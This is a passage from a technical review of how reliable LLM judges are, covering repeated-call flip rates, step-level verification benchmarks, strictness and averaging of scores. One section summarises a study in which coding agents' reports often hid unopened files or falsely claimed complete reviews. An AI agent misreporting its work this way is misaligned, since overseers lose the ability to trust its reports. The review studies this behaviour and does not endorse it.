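That assumes the labels A and B refer to the answers, but the paper uses A for the answer shown first in one place and for GPT-4o-mini's answer in another. If A means the first position, the problem is reversed. A judge with a firm preference for one answer would seem to choose at random, and a flip rate of zero would mean that it always chose the same position. On either reading, the 13.6% mixes order effects with sampling noise. The ambiguity also affects the paper's finding of position bias. A was GPT-4o-mini's majority choice on 21 of the 29 tasks, which could show a preference for the first answer or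 for its own answers.

A better analysis would compute the flip rate separately for each order. Step judging has no pair to order, so any part of the 13.6% that comes from order has no direct equivalent there.

Yagubyan also tested a second prompt on ten of the tasks, with twenty trials for each combination of prompt, task and judge. The second prompt requests the same label but replaces "impartial judge" with "fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds an instruction to think step by step, so it is a little more than a rewording. The majority outcome changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%).

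Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since two sets of twenty trials with the same prompt can also produce different majorities. The flip rates for all 29 tasks suggest this would happen in about 7% of cases, or between one and two of the twenty cases. The prompt probably explains most of the changes, though five cases is a small sample. Repeating calls with one prompt would not reveal errors caused by that prompt.

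### Variation at temperature zero

Yagubyan ran ten trials per task at temperature zero, where a judge should give the same verdict every time. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven tasks, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can slightly alter the computation. If the order of the answers still varied between trials, order effects could also explain the flips, since a judge that chose by position would produce an even split. The comparison with temperature 1 also slightly overstates the reduction in flips, because ten trials tend to show lower flip rates than fifty.

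*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, provides better evidence. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, graded outputs individually, so the order of a pair could not affect the scores. The scores still varied between runs, although the temperature was set to zero and the random seed was fixed. OpenAI's interface does not guarantee identical outputs with these settings.

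In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran judges at temperature zero three to five times per item, with response caching off so that no run could return a stored answer. Across 16 judges, average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where the judge compares chatbot answers, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reliability was almost the same on both, at 0.977 and 0.978. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so these figures may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

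For the newest Claude and GPT models the question hardly arises, because their interfaces do not accept a temperature setting when the model reasons.

### Binary labels from open models

Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* is closer to step judging, because part of it uses a yes-or-no verdict on a single text. The judge reads an article and a summary and answers 1 if the summary is factually inconsistent with the article and 0 if consistent. The test set, SummaC, combines six datasets with 5,212 summaries in total. Three open-weight models each labelled every summary three times at temperature 0.6.

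The table compares each model's alpha with its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries caught and the share of consistent summaries accepted. Guessing would score 50%. For the last column, the models ran without sampling, so repeated runs always gave the same output.

| Judge | Alpha | Single run, mean ± standard deviation | Majority of three | No sampling |
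|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Based on these alphas, making three calls per summary instead of one would cut the variance of the estimated share of inconsistent summaries by 45% for Llama, 25% for DeepSeek and 14% for Qwen. Llama had by far the most noise to remove, but majority voting raised its accuracy by only 2.3 points, slightly less than DeepSeek's. This is probably because Llama was wrong more than half the time on many summaries, so voting reinforced many wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

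Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. It lowered performance by 3.0, 3.0 and 1.4 points compared with the majority vote. Compared with an ordinary single run, the losses were only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

The judges did not become more repeatable when the prompt included worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or both; alpha changed by less than 0.02. Extra runs did not raise alpha either, as expected, because they only make the estimate of alpha more precise.

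### A frontier judge with a narrower question

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found much steadier verdicts. They asked coding agents to review sets of files, then checked whether the agents' reports were honest about what they had read. In 774 cases the agent had left at least one file unopened, and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort judged whether the report admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

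Smyth and colleagues gave the judge the same text eight times for each report. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports, or 91.1%. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time, a flip rate of 2.3%. These figures imply an alpha of at least 0.91. The flip rates in *The Coin Flip Judge?* imply that its two judges would have been unanimous over eight calls on about 58% of tasks.

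Of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, 43 were split between an omission and a false claim, both of which mean the report did not admit the gap. On the binary question of whether a report admitted the gap, the judge's eight verdicts therefore agreed for about 97% of all reports. The study's main result, that 80.4% of these reports were misleading, depends on that question and was based on one verdict per report. When Smyth and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each report, the rate was between 80.5% and 81.7% in 95% of draws.

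Differences in the strength of the judges probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. On SummaC, where all three models judged the same summaries with the same prompt, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79.

Consistency also depends on what the judge is asked. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations and can declare a tie, Qwen3's alpha was only 0.56, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Smyth and colleagues' judge only had to compare a list of the unopened files with what the report claimed. Yagubyan's judges had to weigh helpfulness, correctness and completeness in pairs of answers that were close by design, and they saw the answers in varying order.

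None of these studies varied the judge's strength, the clarity of the criterion and the closeness of the cases separately, so it is hard to say how much each affects repeatability. If the clarity of the criterion matters as much as it seems to, repeatability should vary a lot between steps in a single trace. Checking that 9 + 9 is not 19 is like checking a report against a list of files, but deciding whether a proof has skipped too much is more like choosing between two good answers, and a strong judge may well give different verdicts on it across repeats.

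### Repeated verdicts on reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies whether models settle on an answer before they reason. In a small test, the researchers altered the internal activations of small open models to make them give wrong answers. GPT-5-mini then answered two yes-or-no questions about each short reasoning trace: whether it contained a false statement, and whether its conclusion followed from what it had stated. GPT-5-mini judged 200 of the traces twice.

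The two runs agreed on whether a trace contained false statements in 92.0% of traces, and on whether its conclusion followed in 89.5%. The judge gave one answer much more often than the other on both questions, finding false statements in about four fifths of the traces and a conclusion that did not follow in about three quarters. Alpha, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.75 for false statements and 0.71 for the conclusion. Both values are lower than the alpha of Smyth and colleagues' judge and close to Qwen3's on SummaC.

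Both answers stayed the same for only 81.5% of traces, because either one could change. The more verdicts there are, the less likely they are to all stay the same. If each verdict on a ten-step trace had an independent 92% chance of being the same in a second run, all ten would be the same only 43% of the time.

Every trace ended in a wrong answer, so each must have contained at least one of the two flaws. In the first run, the judge found neither flaw in five traces. In the second, it found at least one flaw in three of those five but again found none in the other two. More calls would probably help with the three. The repeated misses on the other two may be systematic errors, but two runs are too few to tell.

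These are verdicts on whole traces from a small model. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often current frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, change their binary verdict on a single step when the same judgement is repeated. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flip rate of 2.3%, so a recent frontier judge can be very consistent on a clear question, but an evaluator would have to measure the rate for step verdicts. Calling the judge five times on each of a few hundred steps would give a usable estimate.

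### Stable averages and stable errors

Verdicts that change on individual items can still give a steady average. In *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times on each of four measures, such as whether an answer was faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a single output typically had a standard deviation of around 0.05 between runs. The 95% confidence intervals for the average over all 200 outputs were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Dalerci and colleagues note that these intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from poor ones, but about as wide as the gaps between neighbours in their ranking.

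Changing the judge affected scores more than rerunning the same judge. Dalerci and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same outputs as GPT-4o mini, and the standard deviation between the three judges was two to four times that between runs of one judge. Mistral's average faithfulness score was 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.823, a difference about five times the width of the confidence interval from repeated runs. Among the outputs on which the judges differed most about faithfulness, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score 90% of the time. This was often because it rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. More calls to GPT-4o mini would only have measured its stricter standard more precisely.

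*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared repeated scores from two small open-weight judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings. Each judge scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people rated the same answers and agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967. LLaMA's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275, and Qwen's at 0.340.

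LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Its repeated scores had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, while its average distance from the human rating was 27.7 points, so averaging could remove almost none of its error. Most of that error was leniency, with scores 23 points too high on average. The answers came from a very weak model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and both judges are far below the frontier, so the size of the gap may not hold for stronger systems.

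Norman and colleagues found a similar case among the judges they ran at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but favoured one position about 69% of the time when given each pair in both orders.

Stronger models can also be consistently wrong, at least when they answer questions themselves rather than judge steps. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts that the most common answer is correct. The rank correlations were positive but modest (0.20 to 0.59), and agreement was least useful as a predictor for the most consistent frontier model. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, that model reached agreement of about 80% or more in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those.

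## Tests against human labels for each step

Researchers measure how often a judge is right by comparing its verdicts with labels people have given the same steps (gold labels), because repeated calls show only how consistent its verdicts are. Most of these tests use one verdict per step, so their error rates mix sampling variance with systematic error.

### Which steps count as flawed

Suppose a solver works out that x is 2 when it is 3, then does valid algebra with the wrong value. Whether the later steps count as flawed depends on the annotators' rule.

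Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the correctness of steps after an error debatable, so the annotators for *ProcessBench* mark only the first error in a solution, or record that there is none. The judge gets the same task. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step and counts any step that relies on an earlier error as flawed. In an example from its instructions, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are flawed, even though 3 + 5 is 8. The rule follows competition marking, where only a fully correct solution earns full points.

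In the invented trace about x³ = 9x, step 2 counted as correct because it follows from x² = 9. Under the stricter rule it would be flawed, because step 1 had already lost the solution x = 0. Step 3, which states that the squares of 3 and −3 are both 9, is harder to classify because it is true regardless of the earlier steps. If the prompt doesn't state the rule, a judge may assess each step in isolation and miss every inherited error.

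Labeling also needs a rule for omissions, because a proof that overlooks a case may contain no step that is wrong as written. In such proofs, Hard2Verify's annotators mark the conclusion as flawed. If a judge instead flags the step where the missing case should have appeared, it gets no credit for noticing the gap, and its flag counts as a false positive.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

In Hard2Verify, 58% of the steps are correct, so a judge that accepts everything is 58% accurate. Pandit and colleagues therefore report two rates: error recall, the share of flawed steps that the judge flags, and the acceptance rate, the share of correct steps that it accepts. They combine them in a harmonic mean:

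Balanced F1 = 2 × error recall × acceptance rate / (error recall + acceptance rate).

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of flawed steps it flags, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but flagged only 14% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy was 63%, better than chance, but its Balanced F1 was only 24.7.

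Balanced F1 does not depend on how common flawed steps are, which makes it easier to compare across collections, but it does not measure precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right. On Hard2Verify, where 42% of steps are flawed, GPT-5 flagged 79% of the flawed steps and 6% of the correct ones, so about 91% of its flags were right. With the same two rates in a collection where 5% of steps are flawed, only 42% of its flags would be right.

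### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models. The problems come from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in the reasoning of 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, so checking only the answer misses more errors as problems get harder.

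The ProcessBench score is also a harmonic mean, but of two rates for whole solutions: the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the first wrong step, and the share of flawless solutions that it passes. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model, which the team had trained on human step labels, scored 56.5, and the other five scored between 27 and 42. QwQ's score comes from a majority vote over eight samples, while GPT-4o and o1-mini were each run once.

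Small models have since overtaken GPT-4o's 2024 result. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.9 for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left ProcessBench out of their tests of stronger judges. They consider its two easier levels effectively saturated, and because the problems have been public for years, a judge may remember the solutions instead of checking the reasoning. o1-mini already scored 87.9 in 2024, so the benchmark probably has little room left to separate the strongest judges.

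### Frontier models' olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify, from October 2025, is much harder than ProcessBench. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent contests, including 39 from two shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, and 200 solutions remained after the researchers removed those with unsuitable formatting or garbled output. The models made all the errors themselves, and 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, where a judge cannot simply compare a final answer with one it remembers.

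The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had access to the official solutions. Each of the 200 solutions they labelled went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review. Labelling took an average of 90 minutes per solution and review another 63, and the whole project took more than 500 hours. The annotators labelled 1,860 steps, 1,080 as correct and 780 as flawed. Only 42 solutions are free of errors, including four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 attempts.

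Each judge then labelled all the steps of a solution in one call, with reasoning models set to their highest effort. The table shows some of the 29 judges, with accuracy calculated from the two published rates.

| Judge | Error recall | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 88.1 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 62.3 | 95.1 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
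| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 98.2 | 63.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 98.4 | 61.4 | 18.4 |
| Accepting every step | 0 | 100 | 58.1 | 0 |

The weak judges fail by accepting almost everything. The acceptance rate changes little from the top of the table to the bottom, while error recall falls from 79% to 10%. The order roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems themselves, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check solutions.

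They also read the output of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-weight judge with an error recall of 37%, and found that it often accepted steps that lacked a full justification. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. The annotators rejected the step because equality at one point does not make the coefficients match, but the judge accepted it without mentioning the gap. In the other case, Claude Sonnet 4 had split a proof into cases by the size of a number α but covered only one of them. The annotators pointed out the missing case and an underspecified use of a theorem, but the judge accepted this step too.

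Taking a majority vote over repeated calls would help such a judge only on the flawed steps that it flags more than half the time. If a judge flags 14% of flawed steps per call on average, at most 28% of those steps can have a flagging probability of one half or more, since a larger share would push the average above 14%. A majority vote over many calls could therefore catch at most 28% of the flawed steps. GPT-4.1 ran without sampling here, so its average flagging probability may differ from 14%, but it would have to be far higher for majority voting to make it a good judge.

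#### Whole solutions

The 780 flawed steps are in only 158 solutions, about five in each, because later steps inherit earlier errors. A judge that misses the original mistake will usually also miss the steps that depend on it, so the flawed steps amount to far fewer than 780 independent tests.

GPT-5 did better at recognising flawed solutions than at labelling their steps. It flagged at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and in only 6 of the 42 flawless ones (14%). If false flags occurred independently at 5.65% per step, about 41% of nine-step solutions would contain at least one. False flags therefore seem to cluster, although flawless solutions may also be shorter or easier to check.

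#### Asking for every label or only the first error

To find the first error in a solution, an evaluator can ask the model for its location directly, or ask for a label on every step and take the first step marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts on this task. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. It hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's score, and it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9.

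Their explanation is that labelling every step forces the judge to inspect each one closely, which helps only if the judge can tell good steps from bad. Because the results are mixed, they recommend testing both prompts on each judge.

#### Judging one's own solutions

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote solutions and judged them, so each model's verdicts on its own work can be compared with its verdicts on the others'. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted correct steps more often in its own solutions than in the others', but by a smaller margin. Gemini's error recall was lowest on its own solutions.

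That last result may arise because Gemini's mistakes are harder to spot, rather than from favouritism, since GPT-5 also had its lowest error recall on Gemini's solutions. All three judges had their highest error recall on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that each model got right when writing solutions with the share it labelled correctly when judging those same solutions. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a higher judging share is easy to achieve. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares are equal. The judging share is higher whenever the model catches more errors than it raises false flags.

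### Newer judges and a longer prompt

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Amazon published results for newer judges on Hard2Verify. They mainly studied combining several judges, but also scored each one alone. The acceptance rates below follow from their other figures, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Error recall | Precision | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
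| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 81.7 | 89.9 | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 79.4 | 89.0 | 71.2 ± 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 80.8 | 90.3 | 69.5 ± 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.3 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 65.4 ± 4.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly more likely than GPT-5.4 to be right when it flags a step as flawed, but it misses more than a third of the flawed steps. All the proprietary models in the table date from early 2026, so the scores don't show how well Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

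Wang and colleagues' scores are also hard to compare with the 2025 scores because the prompt changed. In Hard2Verify, the judge is asked for a yes or no on each step. Wang and colleagues instead ask the judge to list defects, giving the severity of each, a quotation as evidence and the steps affected, and to discard any defect it cannot describe specifically. A step counts as accepted if it appears in no defect above the lowest severity.

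They tested both prompts on GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the short one and 83.9 with the long one. That difference is small compared with the margin of error, and they used the long prompt for everything else. The drop may be much larger for other models. gpt-oss-120b had scored 74.6 with the short prompt, but it scored between 65.4 and 69.3 in four runs with the long one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, well below the 83.1 of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a loss of ability can't easily explain that gap. The long prompt probably leads many judges to leave out flaws they would have flagged if asked about each step, so Opus 4.6's score of 73.7 may understate its ability.

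Models with similar Balanced F1 scores can also differ in how often they wrongly flag correct steps. GPT-5 scored 85.8 in 2025 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 15% of the correct steps, compared with 6% for GPT-5. It is unclear whether the model or the prompt caused this difference, because Wang and colleagues do not give the two rates for GPT-5.4 with the short prompt.

### Strictness

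A judge's strictness is its general tendency to reject steps. Zhou and colleagues call a judge under-critical when it passes a flawed solution and over-critical when it rejects a flawless one. When they read Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench, its written analysis often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In an under-critical case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge repeated the working without redoing the sum. In an over-critical case, the judge rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the diagram did not clearly define the dimensions.

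To test whether the verdict forms early, Zhou and colleagues looked at the model's activations at the paragraph break just before it discusses a step. They calculated the average difference in activations between breaks before correct rejections and breaks before wrong acceptances, then added it to the activations while the model judged new solutions. At the best setting, this reduced under-critical mistakes on MATH problems by a third. The opposite adjustment, towards leniency, reduced over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. So at least part of the verdict seems to form before the judge writes its analysis of the step, and a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

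When they applied either adjustment to every solution, catching more errors meant rejecting more correct work, and vice versa. A prompt can have the same effect. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised its error recall from 12.8% to 18.0% and lowered its acceptance rate from 94.0% to 78.6%. Balanced F1 still rose from 22.4 to 29.1, because it is a harmonic mean and gives most weight to the lower rate. An evaluator who can't tolerate many false alarms would still prefer the original prompt.

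To avoid the trade-off, they varied the adjustment for each solution according to a small classifier's guess about whether the solution was correct. This raised the error recall of FARE-20B, a model fine-tuned for evaluation, from 28.5% to 37.3% and its acceptance rate from 76.2% to 81.0%. The method requires access to the model's activations, so users of GPT or Claude models cannot use it.

Strictness shifts the flagging probability of many steps in the same direction, so averaging repeated verdicts preserves it.

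### Evidence outside mathematics

DeltaBench consists of 1,236 long reasoning traces by the open-weight models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on science, coding and general reasoning. Each label covers a section of several steps. Wang and colleagues measured a Balanced F1 of 61.8 for GPT-5.4 and 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. Only about one in six of the models' flags matched a label.

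The judges were not lenient here. GPT-5.4 flagged 39% of the sections that the labels treat as sound. Some of those flags may arise because the prompt told the judges to flag everything that depends on an earlier error, which DeltaBench's annotators may not have done. The gold labels also count a section as flawed if annotators found it useless, even if it contains no mistake. Opus 4.6 returned nothing on ten of the longest traces, and Wang and colleagues excluded these from the comparison.

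*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers more fields. One of its five datasets contains 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Two or three experts checked each sentence. The judges were models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them were much worse than a human expert at finding flawed sentences about Lojban, but not at finding those about law or surgery.

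Recchia and colleagues also asked the judges to explain what was wrong, and used another model to compare each explanation with the experts'. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best judges at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. A binary verdict can therefore be right for the wrong reason and still count as correct when error recall is calculated. The hardest cases were explanations of computer code that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Both models and human annotators often missed the faults, and the human experts' explanations matched the reference only 26% of the time.

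### Errors in the gold labels

Experts also disagree about flaws. In ProcessBench, three annotators labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth if needed until three agreed on the first error. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems.

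Recchia and colleagues label a sentence "ambiguous" if only one expert objected to it. They excluded these sentences, 16% to 23% of the total depending on the field, when scoring the judges. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where a judge has to give a verdict on disputed steps too.

What annotators know can also affect their labels. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, clinicians assessed a model's answers to exam questions. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the questions before this and 58% after, while agreement among the second group of clinicians did not change. Hard2Verify's annotators could use language models for help, which might bias some labels towards the models' own verdicts.

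Even a low rate of label errors limits the score a judge can reach. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random and a judge makes no mistakes. If 42% of steps are really flawed, as in Hard2Verify, the judge's measured error recall would be 93%. If 10% are flawed, recall would be 68%, because nearly a third of the steps labelled "flawed" would actually be correct.

When a judge disagrees with a human label, repeated calls can't show which is wrong. If a strong judge flags a step in every call and the gold label is "correct", the judge may have a systematic error on that step or the annotators may have missed a flaw. Such steps are good candidates for another human check.

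### Correct steps and important steps

A step can be correct without contributing anything to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell which steps matter. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's probability of reaching its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. To measure it, they had the model finish the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached that answer.

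Two steps in one geometry solution show why this is hard to judge from the text. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues had four Qwen models rate every step's effect in a single call. In the main test, on traces by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The judges identified these steps better than chance, and larger judges did better. But even the best judge's area under the precision–recall curve was only between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allows.

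Training the judges on measured values helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the judges reached about half of that limit. On traces that ended in a right answer, they reached only 10% to 20% of it. Du and colleagues conclude that a step's importance can be only partly determined from the text. Their judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so a frontier judge might do better, but repeated calls cannot recover information missing from the text.

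Importance in this sense also differs from logical necessity. A step the model would almost certainly have worked out anyway has no measured importance, even if the argument fails without it. An average of repeated verdicts on correctness therefore can't be used to rank steps by how much they contributed to the answer.

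## Experiments on averaging scores for whole answers

In most experiments on averaging, a judge rates whole answers on a numerical scale instead of giving a yes or no on each step. The reported gains are often large, but much of the improvement comes from breaking ties between answers that would get the same score from a single rating. Binary verdicts benefit from this only in some uses.

### Expected scores from token probabilities

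If a judge gives its rating immediately and its token probabilities are visible, an evaluator can compute the average rating from a single call. This average, the *expected score*, weights each possible rating by its probability. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 4 for both answers, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

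*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open-weight models. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The expected score did better in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test category. One test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs. When the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

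Nearly all of that improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings were tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points. Llama's ratings were tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 69% of those, which adds 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

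*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a judge's ratings agree with its direct comparisons of the same answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs when the ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, and on 14.9% when they were expected scores from a 100-point scale. With GPT-4o, the conflict rate fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. Ties affect these figures too, because two equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison prefers one answer.

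Accuracy improved less than consistency. GPT-4o's expected score was closer to the human-checked score than its plain rating was in 50.3% of cases on the 5-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale. The formula published in *TrustJudge* applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Implemented literally, it would turn a 90 out of 100 that a judge gave with certainty into a 51, so the formula should presumably use log-probabilities instead.

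Expected scores were also more informative than the judges' written ratings in the tests of *JudgeMoE*, the method for weighting several judges. Liu and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.310 when the method used only expected scores and 0.263 when it used only written ratings.

### When the judge reasons first

Wang, Zhang and Choi also prompted each judge to give a brief explanation before its rating. The explanation made the rating probabilities much more concentrated. For GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench, rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

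For judges that gave scores, the expected score was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama rated answers separately, its accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But explanations usually helped when the judge chose directly between two answers, especially for the smaller models. The experiment used only one explanation per judgement, generated without sampling. Wang, Zhang and Choi say they did not try averaging over many explanations, which is what averaging repeated calls to a reasoning judge does.

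The rating's probability reflects only the one explanation the model has just written, as with any logprob after a chain of thought. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field, so the verdict token only repeated a decision already stated in the reasoning. A low probability on another verdict was therefore not evidence that the judge had never considered it.

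The variance of a verdict shows how much token probabilities could still help. Let π be the probability of a flag after one particular chain of thought, so that the average of π over all chains is p. The variance of a single verdict then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of π between chains + average of π(1 − π).

Averaging π over k calls, instead of averaging the k verdicts, removes the second part of the variance. If 60% of chains end with π = 0.98 and the rest with π = 0.02, that part is only 8% of the total, so using token probabilities would save very few calls. If half the chains ended with π = 0.7 and the other half with π = 0.5, it would be 96%. Reasoning judges are probably closer to the first case.

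*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) combines the two approaches to judge steps. Its judge writes several critiques of a step, and the method uses the probability of the verdict after each critique. The method needs an interface that returns probabilities, which the strongest models lack.

### Eight ratings instead of one

Lail and Markham ran the clearest test of repeated calls to recent proprietary models. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, covering factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, following exact instructions, and safety. Each example has one good response and three worse ones. The judge rated each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and the response's score was its average rating over k calls. An example counted as correct only if the good response scored higher than all the others, so a tie for first place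 was an error.

The table shows accuracy in percent for three sizes of GPT-5.4 at temperature 1.

| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

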